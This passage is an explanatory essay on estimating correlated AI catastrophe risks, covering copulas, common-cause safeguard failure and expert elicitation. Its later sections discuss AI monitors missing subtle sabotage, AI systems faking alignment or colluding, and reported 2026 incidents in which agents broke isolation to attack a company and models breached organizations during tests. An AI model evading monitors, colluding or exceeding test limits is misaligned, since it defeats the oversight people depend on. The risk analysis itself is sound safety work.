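Disagreement between experts can also act like a driver. Suppose a fifth of the panel gives every risk 42%, everyone else gives every risk 2%, and each expert treats the risks as independent. The average for each risk is 10%, and combining these averages as if the risks were independent gives a total of 85%. But the average of the experts' own totals is 44%. The real panel disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, although each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check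 whether the same experts gave high probabilities to every risk they rated.

### How far the survey's categories overlap

Adding up the 18 risks is a problem both because they are correlated and because some of them describe the same events. Saeri and colleagues chose the list partly to avoid overlapping categories, but they concede that "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap in practice, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong in both.

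Other categories describe causes of harm. "Competitive dynamics" covers races that lead to the release of unsafe systems, and "governance failure" covers regulation that can't keep up. If a company rushes out a model, regulators fail to notice, and a terrorist uses it to start a pandemic, experts could count the same deaths in all four categories. The definition of misaligned AI also mentions systems using dangerous capabilities to seek power, while the definition of dangerous capabilities mentions harm from misaligned systems.

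The rating scale creates more overlap. According to the results page from MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, experts had to use the most severe level if a risk could cause several types of harm. Each probability therefore covers any of ten kinds of catastrophe, from mass death to the collapse of democracy. An expert who feared a total surveillance state could have had it in mind when rating power centralization, large-scale surveillance and loss of privacy.

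Nobody knows how many distinct catastrophes the 18 categories contain. Purely as an illustration, here is the probability of at least one if there are really only six, each still with a probability of 10%:

| | Independent | Shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| 18 distinct catastrophes | 85% | 44% |
| 6 distinct catastrophes | 47% | 28% |

Overlap and correlation both lower the total, but they affect planning differently. Governments should prepare to face two correlated catastrophes at once, whereas two overlapping categories may describe a single catastrophe.

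The survey isn't alarmist, despite its wide range of totals. Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold as high as $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year, so a high probability of at least one such loss by 2030 could be reasonable. It would be wrong, though, to quote the 85% as the probability of a million deaths.

### Ord on combining risks

The philosopher Toby Ord combined much more extreme risks in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six and attributes about ten percentage points of that to AI whose goals conflict with ours. The essay *Critical review of The Precipice* identifies the one-in-six estimate as one of the book's most important claims.

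Ord's other large entries are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers created by humans, and 1 in 50 for other dangers created by humans. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage get 1 in 1,000 each, and natural risks get far less. His entries add up to about 19%, or just under 18% if the risks are independent, while his overall estimate of one in six is 16.7%. A shared driver would produce a gap in this direction, but this one is too small to mean much. Ord says the entries don't quite add up partly because he wants to avoid false precision.

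He discusses the problem in an appendix, where he says he expects most pairs of risks to be positively correlated because they share causes and solutions. He calls the causes "risk factors", and his main example is war between great powers. Such a war could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, encourage states to develop biological ones, and push them to deploy AI before it is safe.

Correlation also affects which risks to work on. The "Principle of Proportionality" in *The Precipice* recommends giving each risk resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk" when risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody knows which is easier. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes this principle and objects that Ord makes hardly any effort to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. The principle is also difficult to apply because a risk's contribution depends on the other risks.

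If two independent catastrophes have probabilities of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one is 28%. Eliminating the smaller risk lowers that total by 8 points, and eliminating the larger lowers it by 18. But if the smaller catastrophe happens only in futures where the larger one also happens, the total is 20%, and eliminating the smaller risk doesn't lower it. The principle is close to correct for small, roughly independent risks, but it can fail badly when a few drivers account for most of the danger.

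In that case it may be better to reduce a shared driver than a single route. In the three-route example, eliminating one route lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe from 20.8% to 16.4%, while halving the probability of the bad world lowers it to 13.3%. Someone who assumed the routes were independent would overestimate the benefit of eliminating one, expecting a fall of 8 percentage points instead of 4.

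Ord's approach makes more sense for existential risks than it would for the MIT survey. The reference entry *Total existential risk* explains that comparing risks by their contribution to the total assumes they differ in probability but not in severity. That is reasonable if every outcome destroys humanity's future, because a second catastrophe would then add little harm. The survey's catastrophes range from a $100 billion loss to extinction, and several could happen one after another, so the probability of at least one is a poor summary of the harm.

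### When nobody can name the driver

Sometimes an analyst suspects that two risks are correlated but can't say why. She can still calculate the *Fréchet bounds*, the lowest and highest joint probabilities that are consistent with the marginal ones. They are named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- the probability that at least one happens lies between the largest pᵢ and the sum of all of them, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1
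- the probability that all of them happen lies between the sum minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative, and the smallest pᵢ

The limits of 10% and 100% for the MIT survey were an example. For the three routes at 10% each, the probability of at least one catastrophe is between 10% and 30%, and for the six steps at 50% each, the probability of the whole chain is between 0% and 50%. These bounds must hold if the individual probabilities are right, but they are often too wide to help with a decision.

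A little information about pairs of events narrows the bounds a lot. Suppose the analyst thinks that any two of the three routes have a 3% probability of both leading to catastrophe. The probabilities of the three routes add up to 30%, and subtracting those of the three pairs leaves 21%. This subtracts too much if all three routes lead to catastrophe, so she has to add back the probability of that, which can't be more than 3%. The probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe is therefore between 21% and 24%, whatever the driver is. The method is less practical for the survey's 18 risks, which have 153 pairs.

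### Copulas

A *copula* is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. It does this by working with ranks. Instead of asking how many people die in a pandemic and how much money a cyberattack costs, it asks how bad each one is compared with the other possibilities for the same kind of disaster. If F and G give the probabilities that X and Y fall below any stated value, the copula C gives the probability that both do:

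P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

The analyst can therefore estimate each risk separately and then decide how the risks move together. Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas for systemic or cascading risks, such as correlated failures across many AI agents. They note that a copula describes how risks move together without assuming that one causes another, and that choosing the right copula can be difficult.

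The most familiar is the *Gaussian copula*. To apply it to two events that each have a 10% probability, a computer draws two numbers from the bell-shaped normal distribution, with some correlation ρ between them. The first event happens if the first number is among the lowest 10% of possible values, and likewise for the second. When all the correlations are the same and positive, the computer can get the same result by calculating, for each event,

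Z = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

where M is a random number shared by every event and ε is a separate one for each. M is a common driver. It just has no name, and it can take any value instead of being either good or bad.

With ρ at 0.5, three routes that each have a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe have a 21.8% probability of causing at least one and a 6.6% probability of causing two or more. The two-world model gives similar figures of 20.8% and 7.7%. A correlation of 0.5 between the hidden numbers produces a correlation of only about 0.25 between the events themselves. An expert who says two risks have "a correlation of 0.5" could mean either type of correlation.

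With the *Student-t copula*, the computer draws the correlated normal numbers and then divides all of them by the same random number. When this number is small, they all become more extreme at once. A setting called the degrees of freedom controls how much the divisor varies, and fewer degrees of freedom mean more shared extremes.

The two copulas can give similar results for moderately bad outcomes but very different results for terrible ones. The table gives the probability that one loss is extreme given that another is extreme, with a correlation of 0.5 and, for the t copula, 4 degrees of freedom.

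| Both losses are among their worst | Gaussian copula | Student-t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit as the share approaches zero | 0% | 25% |

The last row is the *tail dependence*. For the Gaussian copula it is zero at any correlation below 1, so sufficiently extreme losses are almost independent. For a t copula with ν degrees of freedom it is

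λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T(x) is the probability that a variable with a Student-t distribution and ν + 1 degrees of freedom is below x. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29, T is about 0.127, and λ is about 0.25. Even when the correlation is zero, λ is about 0.08 because the numbers still share a divisor.

The choice of copula matters most for the rarest AI disasters. Suppose that two catastrophes each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of both is 1 in a million if they are independent, about 1 in 18,000 with this Gaussian copula and about 1 in 3,800 with this t copula. There is no data on AI catastrophes that could show which copula is right. But if the worst outcomes of several kinds would all come from the same cause, such as a very capable system escaping human control, they should become more closely connected as they get worse. Under the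 Gaussian copula they become less closely connected, which is an argument against using it.

### The Gaussian copula and the 2008 crisis

In 2000 David Li published a method that used copulas to model the chance that companies would default on their debts together. The Gaussian version became a standard tool for pricing securities built from large pools of loans. Many of these securities lost money only if an unusually large share of the loans defaulted, so their value depended on how closely the defaults were correlated. The magazine *Wired* called Li's work "the formula that killed Wall Street" after mortgage securities collapsed in the crisis of 2007–08.

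The numbers that went into the Gaussian copula could matter even more than its lack of tail dependence, which is the popular explanation, and a partly correct one, for why banks didn't expect so many loans to default together. Suppose a security loses money if more than 20% of the loans in a very large pool default, and each loan has a 5% probability of default. With a Gaussian copula, the probability of a loss is about 1 in 9,000 if the correlation is 0.05 and 1 in 23 if it is 0.3. Doubling each loan's probability of default while keeping the correlation at 0.05 raises the probability of a loss to about 1 in 50.

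Much of the mortgage data came from years when house prices, the shared driver, were rising almost everywhere in the United States. A borrower who can't pay but whose house has gained value can avoid default by selling it or taking out a new loan. The data therefore understated both how often people would default when prices fell and how many would default together. A t copula would have allowed for more joint extremes, but analysts would still have had to estimate its correlations and default rates from the same years.

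It isn't clear that people trusted the formula because they didn't understand it. Years before the crisis, the statisticians Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann had explained the dangers of relying on simple correlations, including the Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears later interviewed people who built and used these models in banks, and found that many knew about the faults. Banks also had commercial reasons to keep selling the securities, and had borrowed so much that moderate losses could ruin them. The crisis is good evidence that a model fitted to calm years can badly understate joint losses, but much weaker evidence that a different copula would have prevented those losses.

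Analysts of AI risk have less data than the mortgage analysts, who had plenty of defaults to study. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Elija Perrier, one of their co-authors, to combine copulas with a model of the stages leading to harm and, when there is no AI data, to borrow distributions from other fields. But a correlation borrowed from finance or engineering could easily be wrong for AI, which reintroduces the extra uncertainty that Jackson and colleagues warn about.

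Naming a driver, even a crude one, is usually better than using M, because people can look for evidence about the pace of progress or the strength of regulation but cannot observe M. If no driver comes to mind, the analyst can at least ask experts how likely one of these catastrophes would be if the other happened, which is a question they can answer. For two risks of 10% each, an answer of 10% means the risks are independent, and 32% corresponds to a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5.

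## Estimating how often safeguards fail together

A developer usually puts several safeguards between an AI system and a disaster. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a monitor that watches what the model does, and keep the model on servers with no outside connection. If any one of these is enough to prevent the disaster, it can happen only when they all fail, and shared causes make that more probable. In industries with long records, engineers estimate how much more probable by counting past failures.

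### The beta-factor model

The simplest method is the *beta-factor model*, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable every safeguard, and that the rest happen independently. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, the probability that they all fail is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

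If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they all fail together 0.1% of the time. If β is 0.1, shared causes make all three fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Independent failures, at 9% per safeguard, add 0.09³, or 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the rate for fully independent safeguards.

| Number of safeguards | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
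|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The probability that all the safeguards fail never drops below βq, however many the developer adds. With β at 0.1, adding a fourth safeguard lowers it only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving β instead lowers it to 0.59%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but 1 in 100 if β is 0.1.

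This also means that a mediocre safeguard can be a better addition than a good one. Suppose the first safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second fails 5% of the time, but only when the first has also failed, there is a 5% risk that both fail. If the second instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, that risk is 3%.

### How nuclear regulators count shared failures

The beta-factor model treats every shared failure as total. In reality, a bad batch of parts might disable two pumps out of three. The *alpha-factor model* allows for this by using a separate fraction for each number of failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the formula that US nuclear analysts use. For a group of m components,

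αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

where nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause.

Suppose 100 failure events are recorded in groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 92 of them, two failed in 5, and all three failed in 3, so the alpha factors are 92%, 5% and 3%. These events include 111 pump failures, of which 9, or 8.1%, occurred in triple events. If each pump has a 10% probability of failing, the probability of a triple event is 0.81%. Other combinations, such as a double failure and an unrelated single one, bring the probability of losing all three pumps to about 1.0%. An analyst using the beta-factor model would also count the 10 pump failures from the double events, which makes β 0.17 and the probability of losing all three about 1.8%.

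The analyst first groups components that could fail together. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, groups those with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they share something such as a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of shared failures for the NRC and updates the estimates every five years, using fifteen years of records. When a report doesn't make clear how many components failed, analysts can count part of the event toward each possible number. They then use Bayes' theorem to combine the counts with a starting estimate based on wider experience.

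How often components fail together depends on both the cause of the failure and the type of component. Ma and colleagues report that for one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, the probability that a failure involves two pumps is 1.07% overall but 3.47% when the cause is environmental. Starting estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times higher than the generic ones, while those for pumps are 40–70% lower. An analyst who used a β from nuclear plants for an AI monitor would not know which of these components the monitor resembled.

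Even the nuclear industry is running short of data on shared failures. The database contains 164 from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. This decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues say the estimates will get harder to make and may need a new method.

Analysts of earthquake risk already work with few joint failures to count. Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu (2026), in *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis*, quote an industry rule that assumes a correlation of 1 for identical backup equipment and 0 for everything else. They use a method that allows values in between. The analyst splits the uncertainty about each component's strength, and about the shaking it will receive, into a part shared with other components and a part specific to that component. One example considers two identical water tanks near each other, in an earthquake that gives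 each a 50% chance of failing. The probability of losing both would be 25% if their failures were independent and 50% if they were fully correlated. With the example's figures for shared uncertainty, the probability is about 31%.

An AI developer could reason the same way about two monitors by asking how much of their training they share and whether the same attack would work against both. For two copies of the same model, the rule's correlation of 1 seems a reasonable starting point.

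### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Even safeguards built separately by different people can fail together. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. This works well if the teams make independent mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been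 run on several million.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one was expected. One program from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California, Irvine failed together 325 times, when about two were expected.

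Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved at least two programs.

The results also show why a single β can be misleading. About a fifth of the individual failures happened on cases where another program also failed, but no case caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. With β set at 0.2, the beta-factor model would predict that all 27 regularly fail together.

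The experiment used one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other software, and that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

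### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the proportion of all the programs people might write that fail on a particular input. The probability that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over all inputs, E[θ]. The probability that two both fail is

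E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much the difficulty varies. This is the covariance formula again, with the difficulty of the input as the common driver. Two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. Five programs that vote are then about a hundred times as reliable as one. If their failures were independent, they would be more than 100,000 times as reliable. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, compared with five if failures were independent.

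Now suppose that three AI monitors each miss 2% of ordinary sabotage attempts and 82% of very subtle ones, and that a tenth of attempts are very subtle. Each monitor misses 10% of attempts overall. If they failed independently, 0.1% of attempts would get past all three, but 5.5% do, because the monitors have trouble with the same ones. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, while a human attacker, or an AI system trying to avoid detection, would look for the very subtle kind. In the worst case, where every attempt is very subtle, 55% get past all three monitors.

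Testing may help less than it seems to. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. If developers test every monitor on the same set of known attacks, they will fix the same weaknesses in all of them and miss the same others.

### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

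Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again. Developers can also use one company's model to check another's. Both approaches work better if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, it measures how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on the smaller leaderboard, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33%, and 42% on the larger one, where it would give 13%.

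Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A developer that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

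The 60% and 42% figures describe how often two models give the same answer once both have failed. The beta factor depends on how often a second model fails when the first has failed, so using either figure as β would be a mistake. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, which could lead accurate models to the same mistake.

Their experiment with models as judges is more relevant to safety. When they used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge accepted wrong answers that it had also given, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. A monitor could similarly approve a dangerous action if it and the model it monitors both wrongly classify the action as safe.

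Other tests come closer to measuring joint failure. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models and found that all of them failed on 1.6% of the questions. If the errors were independent, all 15 would fail on only about 1 question in 33,000, even if each model were wrong half the time. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the questions, which would look the same as a failure shared by all the models. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

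A developer can also stop an AI system whenever any monitor raises an alarm, instead of waiting for a majority. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one model had the right answer. On a quiz, nobody knows which model to believe, but under this rule one monitor is enough to stop the system. This rule causes more false alarms, and if there are too many, people will start to ignore them.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

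Nobody has comparable data on whether the techniques for aligning AI systems fail together, so Dung and Mai approached the question by argument. They took seven techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged which techniques each condition threatens. The conditions are:

- developers being unwilling to accept the cost or weaker performance of a safe system
- extreme or sudden jumps in AI capabilities
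- AI systems pretending, from early in training, to share their developers' goals
- AI systems colluding with each other
- narrow training, such as on insecure code, that makes a model misbehave much more broadly
- tasks where checking an answer isn't much easier than producing it
- training whose effects carry over to new situations in dangerous ways

Companies can cheaply add three of the techniques to the way they already train models. In the first, the model learns from human ratings, and in the second, it learns from another AI system's ratings. In the third, called weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and that the second and third, which involve other AI systems, are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer that used all three would therefore have much less protection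 than if the techniques failed independently.

Other combinations look better, such as *debate* with *representation engineering*. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. According to Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both techniques is dangerous behaviour in new situations. They therefore recommend more research on using the two together, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. A design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, avoids most of the conditions, but they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

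Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to learn from, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be vulnerable to both.

An analyst also can't calculate β just by counting shared conditions, because β depends on how probable each condition is and how often each technique fails when that condition occurs. Five unlikely conditions could matter less than one likely one. The analysis does provide a list of possible common drivers, and experts can estimate the probability of each.

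### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

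The agents had at least two reasons to behave alike. Copies of a model share weights, the numbers it learned in training, so whatever leads one copy to join an attack is likely to lead others to join. The agents could also influence each other through their messages. Repeating the test with the same model but no communication would help separate the two effects.

Because the agents' choices are correlated, a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 61% for the probability that an agent joins is too narrow. That interval assumes 1,200 independent trials. If the correlation between agents is 0.5, their choices provide only about as much information as 2 independent trials, and in another run nearly all of the agents might join, or hardly any.

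Anthropic's incidents are also difficult to count, because they may share a cause. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes breaches by three of the company's models during misconfigured tests. If one setup mistake caused all three, they are one common-cause event. Three unrelated mistakes would make them separate failures and lower the estimate of β.

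The same problem can arise across companies. If several developers hire one contractor to run their tests, a mistake by the contractor could expose all their models at once, even if the models have nothing else in common. A β measured from a single developer's safeguards wouldn't include this shared risk. Nuclear analysts face a similar difficulty because their records cover one reactor at a time. Ma and colleagues report a concern that using these records for equipment at different reactors would overstate the risk, since such equipment probably has less in common.

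### Why a few incidents can't give a value for β

Suppose an analyst has records of four safeguard failures, two of which had shared causes. If she began by treating every value of β as equally likely, there is now a 90% probability that β lies between 0.19 and 0.81. If she had records of 400 failures and 20 had shared causes, the 90% range would be roughly 0.04 to 0.07.

The incidents that become public are also a biased sample, because a safeguard's failure may go unreported when another safeguard stops the attack. If all 5 shared failures become public but only 5 of the 95 separate ones do, β appears to be 0.5 when it is 0.05. By the time there are enough failures to estimate β, many of them will involve models that nobody uses any more.

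To estimate β properly, developers would need to record how every safeguard responded to every attempt, including the attempts that failed. When one safeguard stops an attack, the others never face it, but developers can replay the attack against each of them in a test environment.

Suppose a developer tests two monitors on the same 1,000 simulated attacks. Each monitor misses 100 attacks, including 28 that both miss. If the monitors failed independently, they would both miss about 10. Solving the beta-factor formula for a joint failure rate of 2.8% gives a β of about 0.22. If the developer hadn't counted the attacks that both monitors missed, it would know that each misses 10% of attacks but not how often they fail together.

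The records should also include the cause of each failure, the model versions, and anything the safeguards shared, such as training data, a contractor or a supervisor. Developers would have to pool their records, as nuclear plant operators do, to learn about causes that affect more than one company. They would also need to record simulated attacks separately from real ones, since testers may not think of the attacks a real adversary would use.

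Even with good records, very rare joint failures are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a set of safeguards fails together less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently.

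Until such records exist, an analyst can try several values of β and see whether the decision changes. For three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, values from 0.01 to 0.3 give a joint failure rate between 0.2% and 3%. If a developer would go ahead at 0.2% but not at 3%, someone has to judge which values of β are plausible.

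## Eliciting probabilities for rare events

When there are no records to count, as with β for AI safeguards, the analyst has to ask people what they think. Doing this in a structured way is called *elicitation*. Jackson and colleagues think AI risk modelling relies heavily on elicitation partly to make up for the limits of developers' tests. A test can show how many virology questions a model gets right, but the analyst needs the probability that the model's help leads to an epidemic.

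### A procedure for asking

1. Define the harm and the time frame precisely enough that people could later agree on whether the event happened. Even in "a biological attack planned with an AI model's help kills more than 1 million people before 2031", the word "help" needs a definition.
2. Give the experts some reference rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened.
3. Describe the possible states of the common driver. Ask for the probability of each state, then for the probability of the event in each state.
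4. Ask for a range around each answer, such as a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.
5. Show the experts each other's answers and reasons, and let them argue.
6. Ask everyone again, in private, and keep both sets of answers.

The third step also lets the analyst catch inconsistent answers, because an expert's probabilities for the separate states must average to her overall probability. If they don't, only she can say which answer to change.

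The right people to ask are hard to find. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought useful answers would need experts who understand both AI and the relevant field, and there are few of those. Generalist forecasters can do about as well as specialists on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a model would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. Some researchers have tried using language models to simulate experts.

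### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament followed several of these steps. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers.

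Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being right, which is difficult when the question is about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to take the question seriously, but it rewards knowledge of the group as well as of the subject.

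These were the median forecasts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

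The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 35 for a catastrophe by 2030, but by less than a factor of six for one by 2100. The experts' 0.35% is far below the 21.5% that the MIT survey's panel gave to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030. The survey's much lower threshold for a catastrophe could explain most of that gap.

People who scored well at predicting other forecasters' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. The median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 3% among the top fifth of AI experts, though the latter group had only five people. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and talk to each other a lot.

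One follow-up question shows why the first step of the procedure matters. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%. The question did not specify that AI had to be the cause, and their median for extinction from any cause in the main tournament was also 1%, so if they took the question literally, assuming AGI may have made no difference. The assumption appears to have more than quadrupled the risk if the 1% is instead compared with their median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI.

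### How much discussion changes

Months of argument did little to bring the groups together. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a question on which they did converge. The gap fell from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, but one group's estimate was still about ten times the other's.

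The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, but their estimates hardly changed. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end, so more discussion probably wouldn't have narrowed the gap.

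The organizers also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the argument, but the best one they found was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One candidate was an independent body concluding that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. For their numbers to be consistent, the absence of such a finding, which they expected, should lower their estimate only to 0.09%.

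The two groups' headline estimates understate how much they agreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics estimated 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about *when* AI becomes dangerous, which an analyst who asked only about 2100 would have missed.

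### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also asked members of the public about the same risks. Their median answers were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'. The researchers then went back to the same people, showed them eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

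The first of those drops is a factor of 600,000, though the respondents had heard no new argument about AI. In everyday life hardly anyone needs to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, so many people may write "2%" to mean "very unlikely". But the second answer isn't obviously better. When the researchers removed the smallest example from the list, several people chose the smallest number left, perhaps also to mean "very unlikely".

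Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the probability at about 15%. A survey of the US public by the research organization Rethink Priorities also found a median of around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

As of 2024, the institute hadn't run the experiment on experts or superforecasters, so it doesn't show that experts' estimates are also 600,000 times too high. People who have thought about a question for years may change their answers less. Treating the two answers as equally good and averaging them would be a mistake, because the mean of two very different numbers depends almost entirely on the larger one. If an analyst thinks 2% and 1 in 30 million are equally likely to reflect what people believe, the mean is 1%,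 only half the higher estimate.

The experiment shows that a survey median of 2% is not evidence that the public thinks the risk is 2% rather than, say, 0.02%. An analyst can reduce the problem by asking for both a percentage and a "1 in X", then showing each expert any contradiction between the two. She can also ask whether the catastrophe is more likely than rolling three sixes in a row, which is 1 in 216, and whether it is more likely than rolling eight in a row, which is about 1 in 1.7 million. An expert who answers no to the first and yes to the second has placed the probability between those two values.

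Forecasters can practice on risks whose frequency is known. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger put the real figure at about 1 in 50,000. Questions like this let researchers find out which ways of asking produce accurate answers when the probabilities are small, though one success proves little and an AI catastrophe has no base rate to check against.

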